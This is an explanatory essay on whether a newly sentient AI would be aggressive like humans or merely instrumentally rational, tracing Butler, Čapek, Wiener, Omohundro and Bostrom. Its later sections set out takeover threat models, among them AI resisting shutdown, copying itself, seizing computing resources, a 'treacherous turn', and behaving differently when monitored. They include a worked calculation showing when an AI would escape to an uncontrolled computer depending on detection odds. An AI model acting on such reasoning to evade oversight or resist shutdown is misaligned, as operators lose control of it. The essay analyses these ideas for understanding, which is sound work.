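# Would a newly sentient AI be aggressive like a human, or only instrumentally rational?

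## Sentience, goals and aggression: what the question asks

The idea that a machine might wake up and attack its makers is older than the computer, and it has moved from fiction into research and the news. The everyday version of the question is whether a machine that became sentient tomorrow would turn on us. The usual picture comes from two films. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL turns on a spaceship's crew to save itself, and in *The Terminator*, a defence network called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* mentions both and argues that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world. In September 2026, ABC News reported in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* that warnings from inside the AI industry had revived the dispute.

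Part of the disagreement comes from the wording. "Became sentient" suggests a machine that starts to feel. People who fear such a machine usually also picture it as clever enough to win a fight and wanting something worth fighting over, though feeling, cleverness and wanting are separate traits.

### Feeling, ability and aims

Sentience is the capacity to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. The review *Animal sentience* notes that some writers use the word for the capacity to have any subjective experience, which is more commonly called "consciousness". The narrow sense matters more here because a being that saw colours and heard sounds, but to which nothing ever felt good or bad, would have no grievance.

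*AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (VanRullen, 2025) adopts the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. This ability can serve any aim it is given. Having a goal, by contrast, means acting to bring about one result rather than another.

Sentience, intelligence and goals can each be imagined without the other two. A thermostat that holds a room at twenty degrees has a goal in a thin sense, but no feeling and almost no intelligence. A program that can finish any half-written mathematical proof, good or bad, would be intelligent in at least one respect, yet it need not feel anything or prefer one proof to another. For sentience, *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch, 2024) gives the example of software that copies an animal's brain neuron by neuron. A copied mouse might well feel pain without being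 very intelligent. To imagine it without goals as well, we have to suppose that it feels pain but doesn't try to do anything. This is the hardest separation to make, since one can fairly object that being in pain already involves wanting the pain to stop.

### Whether sentience would change behaviour

VanRullen imagines a method that makes an existing AI system conscious without changing its intelligence, like the fairy's wand in *Pinocchio*. He compares the intelligence of current systems to that of a cockroach or a mouse, an analogy he calls deceptive, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Someone who rates current systems far higher can still argue that any danger the conscious system poses was already there before it became conscious.

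In a passage that VanRullen quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines an expert who analyses a program and finds that running it will destroy humanity. Russell says that learning the program also produces consciousness "makes absolutely no difference" to the prediction. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a system with no inner experience could similarly deceive people by working out when they are monitoring it and behaving differently when they are not. Rieck, in *Consciousness Is Overrated Anyway (for AI)*, makes the comparison with a boot, which hurts the person it stamps on whether or not its wearer is conscious.

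Russell's example keeps the program fixed, but asking what would happen if a machine *became* sentient means comparing a sentient machine with one that isn't. On many theories of consciousness, the sentient machine would have to run different computations, which may well make it behave differently. Russell is right that sentience adds nothing to a forecast once the program's behaviour is known, but his example leaves open whether the changes that made a program sentient would also make it more or less dangerous.

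The best reason to think they would matter is that pain gives a creature a motive nobody had to design. A machine that found its work painful, or dreaded shutdown, would have its own stake in how people treated it, whatever task they had set. VanRullen grants that an otherwise harmless AI might attack humanity because it was "conscious and mistreated". Birch reports the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's worry that people may create, perhaps without noticing, large numbers of artificial workers whose lives consist of boredom, frustration and pain.

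Even a machine that suffered would attack only if it had the means to retaliate and saw violence as a better way out than refusing or pleading. It could also feel pain without fearing death. If its existence were mostly misery, it might have good reason to welcome being switched off.

Feeling could also make a machine gentler. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano, whom VanRullen quotes, calls computers without consciousness "sociopaths" and thinks machines need it to treat people with care. VanRullen agrees that empathy may require consciousness, but says it requires other things too, and that conscious humans have so far been the main source of threats to human survival. He also describes how consciousness could increase the danger. If some advanced abilities require it, companies pursuing them will end up building conscious machines, and the most capable systems, hence the most dangerous,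 will be conscious.

A machine's beliefs about its own sentience might also affect its behaviour, whether or not they are true. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that is provably non-conscious and knows it. If an experimenter activated the system's internal representation of pain, it could reason that nobody was being hurt, and comply. A system that believed it was conscious might come to see itself as a "utility monster", philosophers' term for a being whose pleasures are so great that everyone else's interests should give way to them. This thought experiment assumes a proof of non-consciousness that nobody can yet supply.

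A machine's statements about its own feelings are poor evidence that it has them. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, one of the company's chatbots, had become sentient. According to The Swaddle's *How Much Should We Worry About AI Sentience?*, he asked what it was afraid of, and it answered that being turned off "would be exactly like death for me". LaMDA was a language model, a system that learns to produce text from text, and human writing is full of people who fear death, so one would expect such an answer whether or not it felt anything. Treating the answer as proof of fear is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human motives or feelings to something without evidence that it has them. People could also make the opposite mistake and deny feelings to a system that has them. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (2025) reports that experts thought the AI systems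 of the time were unlikely to be sentient, but that a range of theories of consciousness would make sentient AI a realistic possibility in the near term.

### Ends, means and two kinds of aggression

If sentience does not settle what a machine would do, its goals might. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal only because it helps achieve a final goal. If a woman runs for a train to see her sister, the visit is her final goal and catching the train is an instrumental one. She would stop running if her sister phoned to say she was already at the woman's front door, because catching the train would no longer help them meet.

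*Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes an AI that steers a robot across a street to fetch coffee. The AI doesn't need a survival instinct to avoid the trucks, because it can't complete the task if the robot is smashed.

Psychologists divide aggression along much the same line. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior*, a long-term study of children, uses the psychologist Hartup's distinction between hostile and instrumental aggression. Hostile aggression is harm done out of anger, hatred or a wish to dominate. A man who starts a brawl because someone insulted him wants to hurt that person. Instrumental aggression is harm done as a means to something else, without ill will. A robber who threatens a cashier wants the money and would rather take it from an unguarded till. The difference appears even in toddlers, who are much more likely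 to tug at another child's toy than to hit or kick for no apparent reason.

Other researchers call roughly this pair "reactive" and "proactive" aggression, as *Neuropsychological assessment of aggressive offenders* explains, or speak of hot and cold blood, as in *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment*. These terms do not match the pair exactly when it comes to dominance. *Measuring proactive-instrumental aggression in adolescents and young adults* associates dominance, along with the acquisition of resources, with the cold, goal-directed kind. But some people want dominance for its own sake, and harm that comes from that wish belongs with anger and hatred. A machine that took control of people only to protect its electricity supply, by contrast, would be showing instrumental aggression.

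Human acts often mix the two. For example, a robber may enjoy the cashier's fear. The same study of young people notes that the two forms rarely occur independently, and *Maladaptive Aggression* reports the psychologists Bushman and Anderson's objection that a strict division oversimplifies what aggressors do. This matters for the phrase "aggressive like a human" because in people, calculation comes with temper, pride and fear. A machine might be the first agent able to plan a robbery without them, and intuitions drawn from human violence tell us little about what calculation would look like alone.

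Some harm falls outside both categories. *Virtual Reality for Aggression Assessment* defines aggression by an intention to cause harm that the victim wants to avoid. A machine that drained a reservoir to cool its processors, without considering the town that drank from it, would leave the town without water but would not intend to harm anyone. *If Anyone Builds It* makes a related point about chess programs, which can crush a human opponent without feeling competitive.

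So the motive may make no difference to the victim, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to predict or prevent the harm. The robber leaves once he has the money, and may not come at all if there is an easier way to get it. Neither is true of a man who came to hurt somebody.

### How developers make a language model

Most of the AI systems now at the centre of this debate are language models, whose origin is unlike that of an animal or a hand-written program. Developers make them in two stages. In pre-training, they adjust a neural network until it predicts well how passages continue in a vast body of text, most of it written by humans. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) illustrates what good prediction requires with a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants. To continue the story plausibly, a model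 has to represent what each of them believes and wants. It thus learns to simulate a great many personas, which are human or fictional characters picked up from the text. In post-training, developers use dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant to adjust the network further, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less so.

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) compared the internal activity of three models in their default state with their activity while each played up to 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. It concluded that post-training moves a model towards the Assistant character but tethers it there only loosely.

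Marks and colleagues, writing on a blog of the AI company Anthropic, think it is risky to ascribe beliefs or values to the network as a whole. They think it makes more sense to ascribe them to the Assistant, because it is something like a character in a story, and readers ascribe motives to characters all the time. Whether a human description fits an AI system therefore depends partly on whether it describes the network or the Assistant. This distinction doesn't settle whether the system is sentient, since readers can ascribe motives to David in the story without supposing that he feels anything.

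### Four answers

Writers have given four main answers to the everyday question. The most familiar is that the machine would be aggressive as humans are, resentful of its makers or eager to rule them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' reasoning about AI risk into chains of argument, gives some indication of how common this view is. It finds four speakers whose reasoning includes a hostile machine uprising. It also finds four who argue that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, and that it is dangerous because people fail to understand such a mind.

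That second line of thought implies that the machine would have non-human goals but would still seek survival and resources as means to them. It draws on the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, and on the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental ones. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) denies that either thesis applies to real-world intelligence, and sees no sentience in today's AI programs and no motive to enslave or exterminate anyone. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, likewise writes in an essay quoted in Down To Earth's *Species of our making* that language models have no drive to survive and no underlying motivations. But he also describes them as built to accomplish goals that humans set, which is the only kind of goal the coffee robot has.

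A more reassuring answer is that the machine would hold back because it depends on people to run the power stations and repair the hardware. The remaining answer is that the machine would behave like the characters in its training text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) offers some experimental support. It trained models further on stories about human characters and found that the characters' traits could carry over to the Assistant, even though the stories gave no direct evidence of what the Assistant was like. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the resulting worry that an assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers may hold values nobody intended.

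These answers are more compatible than they seem. Dependence is part of the machine's situation, so it can restrain a machine whatever its goals, provided the machine considers the harm to itself. It would work best on a calculating machine. Enraged people sometimes attack even when doing so ruins them, and a machine with a human temper might do the same.

Learning from characters explains where a machine's behaviour comes from, but not what that behaviour will be. The training text includes nurses, murderers and fictional AIs such as HAL. A model could reproduce human hostility from this text without an evolutionary history or any feeling of anger, or it could reproduce patience and kindness.

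The two answers conflict over final goals. A machine that wants to dominate people for its own satisfaction does not have the indifferent, non-human aims that the instrumental answer describes, though it would need power and materials just as much. Learned human-like characters and non-human goals seem incompatible for the same reason, but a single system might contain both. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the network has aims of its own behind the Assistant. If it does, the human-like Assistant could be acting on behalf of something quite unlike it.

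## 1863 to 1960: Three early pictures of machine behaviour

Writers gave most of these answers long before language models existed. In 1863 Samuel Butler argued that machines would look after people because the machines needed them. Karel Čapek's 1920 play showed human-like machines rebelling, and in 1960 Norbert Wiener described machines that could do great harm by following their instructions.

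### Butler: machines that need servants

Butler was a young Englishman living in New Zealand. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, he got a copy of Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the pseudonym Cellarius. It treats machines as a new kingdom of life, all descended from the lever, in which usefulness to people determines what survives, as natural selection does among animals. The watch had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. People were giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which Butler thought would do for them what intellect had done for humans, and he expected humans to become the inferior race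 in the course of ages.

The machines that Butler imagines succeeding humanity feel no jealousy, greed or ambition, and they have more self-control than the wisest person. Humans feed and repair them, and are to them what "the horse and the dog are to man".

Butler expects machines to treat people kindly because people, on the whole, treat their animals kindly and depend on them. Machines would depend on people at least as heavily, since they would need humans to build, fuel and repair them and to turn their wrecks into new machines. He argues that if every animal in Great Britain except man died while the country was cut off from foreign trade, the loss of human life would be terrible, and that machines would be as badly off, or worse, if mankind disappeared.

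Butler says that humans would probably live better under this arrangement than in their "present wild state". But he also claims that meat-eating has added far more to the happiness of animals than it has taken away, so his idea of kindness allows slaughter. He points out that machines could not eat us, but a farmer who needs a herd does not need every cow in it, and decides which ones breed. Even if Butler is right about dependence, the machines would need only as many humans as they had work for. They would not need to give those humans, whom he calls "patient slaves" elsewhere in the letter, any say in how they live.

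The protection might also end if machines could reproduce without people. Butler concedes that they may eventually develop reproductive organs, because people have an interest in building such organs. Machines were already helping to make machines in 1863, though he thought full independence was very remote. The same weakness applies to the modern dependence argument, which holds that an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who keep it running.

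The letter has a further difficulty, because Butler describes a machine's mind as "a spirit that knows no wants", but a machine that wanted nothing would have no reason to preserve its servants. The best way to rescue the argument is to leave out the machines' motives. A dairy farmer gets up when his herd needs milking because he loses money if he stays in bed, though no cow intends to wake him. Butler describes something similar when he writes that more people every day spend their lives tending machines. On this reading, machines come to rule because people profit from serving them, whether or not the machines want anything.

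Butler ends by calling for people to destroy every machine immediately. If that is impossible, he says, our servitude has already begun. The letter is partly a joke, but he has just promised his readers a comfortable life, so his call to destroy the machines suggests that he didn't think comfort was enough.

### Čapek: the robots that became more human

Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* gives machines the passions that Butler left out. He wrote it in 1920, and it opened in Prague early the next year, according to an online introduction to the play. The robots are made of artificial flesh, and in the 1923 English stage version they begin as intelligent workers with almost no feelings and no wish to survive. The engineer who designed them removed everything that did not help them work. When a visitor, Helena Glory, asks the robot typist Sulla whether she would let herself be cut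 to pieces, Sulla answers "Yes". Another robot says that he isn't afraid of death.

The factory's managers then add feeling, for two reasons. Dr Gall, the head of the physiological department, is working on pain nerves because robots keep breaking their fingers in the machinery. He admits that pain won't make them happier but says it will protect the company's goods from damage. Later, Helena persuades him to make some robots more human. She hopes that robots who resemble people will understand people better and be unable to hate them. Her husband Domin, the general manager, tells her that "nobody can hate man more than man".

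Gall's work produces Radius, a robot with an unusually good brain whom Helena has put in charge of the library. He smashes statues, refuses to work and announces, "I want to be master over people." When Gall pricks him with a needle and tells him that he will be ground to powder, Radius trembles, and his heart flutters like a frightened person's. Radius shows hostile aggression and, unlike Sulla, fears death.

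The characters disagree about whether Gall's changes caused the revolt. Gall blames himself. Busman, the business manager, calculates that only one robot was altered for every million ordinary ones and concludes that the changes are "of no consequence". He blames the number of robots, which the company kept increasing because customers kept ordering more. Governments had also armed robots and used them as soldiers. A newspaper reports that robot troops have killed more than seven hundred thousand civilians, and Helena assumes that a commander ordered the killings.

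These explanations fit together better than Busman thinks. The robots' manifesto is an order to kill all mankind, and ordinary robots had already learned to obey such orders. A few hundred robots who hated people could therefore have led millions who felt nothing. An ordinary robot would then have killed because of other robots' hatred, and anyone who inspected it for anger would have found none.

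The manifesto is also partly a calculation. It tells the robots to spare the factories, railways, mines and raw materials, and to go back to work when the killing is over. The robots plan for what they will need, but they leave out the people who know how to make robots. The managers have been counting on this because they hold the only written formula, and Domin expects the robots to submit once they discover that they cannot make themselves. Busman wants to trade the formula for safe passage by ship, but Helena, horrified that human children are no longer being born, burned it that morning. Busman offers the robots half a billion in money instead and dies when he touches the electrified railing.

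A year later the robots have mined a billion tons of coal for future generations that they cannot produce. Eight million robots have died, and the rest will be gone within twenty years. They have spared one man, Alquist, because he works with his hands as they do. They offer him the earth in exchange for the formula, but he is a builder and doesn't know it.

The robots in the play harmed themselves by killing the people they depended on, but they attacked before they understood that they needed them. The dependence Butler relied on can restrain a machine only if the machine knows what it would lose, and Domin never told the robots. It is harder to say whether knowing would have stopped Radius. He hated people enough to ask for the stamping mill rather than work for them, though he was afraid when Gall threatened him with it.

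When Alquist asks why the robots destroyed mankind, Radius, who had read everything in the library, answers, "Slaughter and domination are necessary if you would be human beings. Read history." Čapek thus gives him a second source of human motives besides nerves, which is imitation. Imitation has become important again with language models that imitate fiction.

Human-like feeling doesn't always lead to violence in the play. In the final scene, two robots who have fallen in love, Primus and a second Helena, each offer to die in the other's place, though Primus also threatens to kill Alquist to protect her. The robots become dangerous in a human way because Čapek has a character make them more human. He later said that he "was much more interested in men than in Robots", and the play is better evidence about people's fears than about what artificial workers would do.

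### Turing and Wiener: control without hatred

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing returned to Butler's prediction in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. *Irony with a Point*, a study of Turing's views on intelligent machines, quotes the passage. Turing says that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," he continues, citing Butler's *Erewhon*, a novel that developed ideas from the 1863 letter.

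Turing's "therefore" rests on the machines' long life and sharp wits, which would make them able to take control, but he doesn't say why they would do it. Perhaps they would want power, or perhaps people would hand over one decision after another because the machines decided better. His reference to Butler makes the second reading somewhat more likely. So does the suggestion in *Irony with a Point* that he was thinking of intellectuals afraid for their jobs, since a machine can take over someone's job without wanting it.

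In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) explained more fully how people could lose control of a machine that had no wish to escape. He was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had written *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in living things and machines. His article in *Science* argues against the idea that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does.

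Wiener's counterexample is a program that plays checkers. The simplest version scores every possible move on factors such as the pieces it would gain or lose and how freely its pieces could move, then plays the move with the highest score. A learning version occasionally reviews the record of past games, works out which weighting of these factors best separates the games it won from those it lost, and plays on with the new weighting. Wiener reports that after ten to twenty hours, such machines could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. The programmer had written every rule but could not foresee the strategy they produced.

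Such a machine is dangerous when it pursues the wrong purpose. Wiener imagines a bottle factory with a program that maximises production. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener compares this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a talisman grants a man's wish for £200 literally. He receives the money as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery, because he did not specify that his son should be unharmed.

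Wiener's second condition is that the machine acts faster than people can understand what it is doing, since they could otherwise correct a mistaken instruction before it did much harm. He compares these people to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, someone with a working off switch may not know when to use it. Wiener therefore warns us to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

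Neither condition requires malice or feeling. The first is a mismatch between what people asked for and what they wanted, and the second is a difference in speed. The bottle factory's program would ruin the owner whether it enjoyed making bottles or felt nothing. The program doesn't have to be cleverer than the owner, either. Wiener thought the brain would remain better than machines at some level of reasoning for a long time, but a machine that is only faster can finish a task before anyone understands how it did it.

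The factory is a rather weak example, because the owner could have looked into his warehouse during those six months and stopped production. Wiener's military example is stronger. Suppose an army uses a learning machine to decide when to launch its missiles. The army cannot train it on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. It has to use a war game whose rules define victory. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing "national survival", and nobody can call back the missiles. The machine would intend to harm the enemy, as its makers asked, but it would destroy its own country without ill will.

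Wiener also compares intelligent machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both clever and obedient, but Wiener argues that complete intelligence and complete subservience "do not go together". He imagines a Greek philosopher who belongs to a less intelligent Roman and ends up directing his master. This argument is weaker than the one about purposes, because a Greek slave had wishes of his own before anyone bought him, and Wiener gives no reason to think a machine would. The comparison works better if the master comes to rely on advice he cannot check, because then he could lose control even to an adviser who wanted nothing for himself.

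In Wiener's examples, people try to switch the machine off too late, or don't know that they should. He does not claim that a machine would resist being switched off. The claim that a machine might protect itself to finish its task came later.

### Where the motives come from

Butler assumes that greed and ambition are human traits that machines will not acquire. His theory of selection offers some support, since people choose machines for their usefulness and would have little use for a jealous one. But the theory explains only which machines people keep making. It does not explain why machines would care about their own survival, as Butler's would need to if they were to treat us well.

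In Čapek's play, the robots' motives come from their makers. Gall builds fear and irritability into some of the robots, and Radius finds an example to follow in human history. Because Radius was both altered and given the use of a library, we can't tell from the play whether reading alone would have made him a tyrant. Even before Gall's changes, robots sometimes threw down their tools and gnashed their teeth. The managers called this a mechanical fault, while Helena thought it might be a kind of revolt. If the managers were right, the company could have avoided the robots' hatred by leaving them unaltered.

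Wiener's machines get their purposes from people's instructions, so leaving out anger and pain would not make them safe. The machines in the bottle factory would still make as many bottles as possible, because the owner told them to.

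## 2008 to 2014: Non-human goals and shared means

Wiener gave no reason why a machine without fear or pride would resist being switched off. Between 2008 and 2014, a few writers argued against the assumption that an intelligent mind would have human passions, and then gave such a reason.

### Why human motives are a special case

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made that attack in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book published in 2008. He starts by arguing that complex machinery can evolve only if nearly every member of a species comes to have it, because each gene involved is useful only if the others are usually present. If an organ needed ten genes working together and half the population carried each gene, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten. One robin may therefore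 have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

Yudkowsky thinks human emotions work the same way. He cites research finding that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. Because we have these in common, we can predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place. Doing this misleads us about anything built differently. For example, covers of old science-fiction magazines sometimes showed a giant insect carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably hadn't considered why an insect would be attracted to her.

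People also fall into this habit when they know better. Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which the psychologists Barrett and Keil told people stories about God, who the subjects believed could be in several places at once. Other subjects heard the same stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer with sensors covering the whole earth. When people retold the stories or answered questions about them, they tended to describe God as being in one place and doing one thing at a time. They did the same with Uncomp, though less strongly.

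Yudkowsky then asks his readers to picture a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny circle and biological life a slightly larger one, while "artificial intelligence" could refer to almost anything on the rest of the map. Two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. On this view, anger and the wish to dominate are traits that evolution built into humans, and a machine with a different history would have them only if its makers or its training put them there.

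The same reasoning applies to kindness, so it may be less reassuring than it sounds. Yudkowsky's essay *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, on the site Read the Sequences, describes biologists before 1966 who believed that predators would restrain their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. Michael J. Wade later created in a laboratory the very rare conditions under which selection could favour restrained groups. The adult animals adapted by eating eggs and larvae, especially female larvae. The biologists had predicted the solution they would have preferred themselves.

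Yudkowsky uses the term "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that a machine will do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that is no reason to expect one. He finds the same mistake in arguments that an AI would wipe out humanity, or save millions of lives, because it was able to.

The map shows only which minds are possible, and developers don't pick from it at random. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Quintin Pope argues that real AI systems should occupy only a small corner of the map, as humans do, and that they differ mainly because developers train them on different data. If he is right, a language model trained on human writing might be much closer to us than to most of the map. Yudkowsky's argument still holds in a weaker form. Nobody can infer a machine's motives from its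 intelligence alone, so we have to look at how people built it.

### How a chess robot acquires drives

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argues that we can predict a good deal about what a machine will do without knowing its goals. He describes "drives" that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have, and defines them as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short talk he gave in March 2008, derives these drives for a robot whose only goal is to play chess.

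The chess robot would resist being switched off for the same reason that a robot sent to fetch coffee avoids the trucks. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's organisation Self-Aware Systems, adds that a machine could protect its goal by copying itself and spreading the copies out, so that losing any one copy would matter less. Each copy would usually still want to survive, because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

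The robot would also protect its goal. Omohundro represents an agent's goals by a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number for how desirable it is. He imagines a malicious arsonist persuading an agent that loves books to adopt the goal of burning them. An agent that loved books would guard against such a change, because it would lead to fewer books. Yudkowsky similarly says he wouldn't knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. A machine with kind goals would therefore have as much reason to preserve them as a chess robot has to preserve its goal of playing chess.

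Omohundro allows a few exceptions to goal protection. An agent might have an unusual goal that refers to its own utility function, or it might delete parts of that function to save storage. Another exception, which he credits to Carl Shulman, is that an agent in a conflict may benefit from giving itself a real desire to retaliate, even when retaliating would harm it, and letting its opponents see that desire so that they have a reason to leave it alone. A machine with no ill will could therefore have an instrumental reason to acquire some. Its opponents would have to be able to inspect its goals, and if the deterrent worked, the machine would never have to retaliate. But it would now want revenge as an end in itself, which is hostile aggression, without having evolved that desire or copied it from anyone.

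Resources help with almost any goal. Omohundro lists space, time, free energy and matter, and the chess robot could use all of them, for instance to run more computers and search for better moves. Its goal of playing chess gives it no reason to care who owns the computers, so Omohundro expects it to break into other machines and steal what it needs.

Self-improvement follows because a better algorithm helps the robot in every later game. Omohundro thinks forbidding this is hopeless. If the designers keep the robot away from its own code, it will treat the barrier as one more problem to solve. If they make it feel sick at the thought of changing itself, it might build a separate agent to do the work. But this example assumes that the revulsion covers only the robot's own code. A robot that felt just as sick at the thought of building a helper would have no reason to build one. The example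 shows that such prohibitions are hard to write, but not that they must all fail.

Omohundro also thinks a self-improving system would remove inconsistencies from its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ending up anywhere better. A machine that found such a loop in its preferences would have a reason to fix it, and Omohundro expects this process to end in a perfectly consistent economic agent. This is one of the weaker steps in his argument. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes such an agent in his analysis but doubts that optimisation has to produce one.

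In the talk, Omohundro compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot would share the sociopath's indifference to people, but a human sociopath may also hold grudges and enjoy humiliating someone. The robot would have no interest in anyone who neither threatened its chess playing nor had anything it could use.

### Bostrom's two theses

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) turned these ideas into two theses. His orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Almost any level of it could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could want only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

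Bostrom accepts that a few combinations of intelligence and goals may not occur. A very simple mind may lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible in principle, so it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy. Bostrom thinks a machine with a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human values. That is a separate claim about engineering, and it is less obvious now that developers train their systems on human writing. He also doesn't rule out a machine with human motives. A digital copy of a human brain might inherit them, although the copying could corrupt them.

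Bostrom uses the instrumental convergence thesis to predict what agents will pursue even when he doesn't know their final goals. He claims that attaining certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chances of realising its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those values. His list resembles Omohundro's: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower must hold back. People don't normally say that someone has a drive to fill out a tax return, though most people have good reason to do it.

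Each of these reasons can fail. Software that easily copies itself may care little whether any one copy survives, so Bostrom considers preserving the goal more basic than preserving the machine. Even then, an agent may change its goals to win the trust of partners who can inspect them. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its brain. New technology can take more resources to develop than it saves. Resources may not be worth collecting for an agent that can't easily turn them into anything useful, or whose rivals have already taken them.

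These exceptions are least reassuring in the case that worries Bostrom most, a superintelligence with advanced technology and no serious rivals. By launching a single self-copying probe, it could begin to collect the resources of other solar systems. Even a machine whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would then have reason to gather matter without limit and to remove threats to itself. Humans might be threats, Bostrom notes, and "they certainly constitute physical resources". Yudkowsky made the same point in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, who quotes him as saying that "an AI doesn't need to specifically hate you to hurt you" (Caplan 2016).

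Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the two theses as steps in a longer argument. The first superintelligent system might gain enough of a lead to shape the future alone, its final goals might be nothing like ours, and it would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit. The book also describes a "treacherous turn", in which a machine cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom had already raised this idea in the 2012 paper, writing that if the pi calculator expected more digits from destroying humanity than from cooperating, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

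### When resisting shutdown pays

A small calculation shows how such a turn could happen. Suppose an AI system has a week to translate an archive. The finished translation is worth 1 to the system and an unfinished one is worth 0. There is a 0.20 chance that the operators will shut the system down early because they need the computers, and nothing else can go wrong. If the system accepts this risk, its expected value is 0.80.

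The system could also resist by moving itself to a computer that the operators don't control. Moving takes 0.05 off the expected value but cuts the risk of shutdown to 0.02. Resisting is then worth 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, so the system resists, for the same reason that it would download a better dictionary.

Now suppose that the operators have a 0.3 chance of noticing the resistance, and that they end the task if they do. The system then finishes only if they fail to notice and the small remaining risk doesn't occur, so resisting is worth 0.7 × 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.636. Complying is worth more, at 0.80, so the system now complies, even though its goal and intelligence haven't changed.

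Obeying becomes the better option for the system once the chance of detection rises above about 13 per cent. If the system became better at hiding and the chance fell to 10 per cent, resisting would be worth 0.832 and it would resist again, even though its goal had not changed. Obedience under close supervision is therefore weak evidence of how such a system would behave without that supervision.

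The argument requires a goal that depends on what happens after shutdown. If the system finished on Tuesday and the operators shut it down on Wednesday, it would lose 0.05 by resisting and gain nothing. The system's continued operation must also affect the result. If the operators planned to start an identical copy the next morning with all the work saved, shutdown would mean only a night's delay. Finally, the system must be able to foresee that shutdown would interrupt the job and to plan a way around it that has a real chance of success.

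The calculation doesn't include fear, anger or any other experience, so a system could carry it out whether or not it was sentient. Adding fear would not necessarily make the system more rebellious. With a 0.3 chance of detection, resistance raises the total risk of shutdown from 0.20 to 0.314, so a machine that dreaded shutdown would have even more reason to comply.

The system might also care about other things. If it placed a value of 0.2 on not defying its operators, resisting would be worth only 0.73 even when nobody could catch it, so it would comply. But if the finished translation were worth 10 instead of 1, accepting the risk would be worth 8 and resisting 9.55, so it would resist even though it still placed the same value on not defying them.

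### Whether intelligence would correct bad goals

Many people find Bostrom's sand-counting machine absurd. They feel that a mind able to outwit everyone on earth would notice that counting sand is pointless, or at least that killing people to do it is wrong. Some philosophers hold a view that would support them, that there are objective moral facts and that anyone who fully understands these facts will want to act on them.

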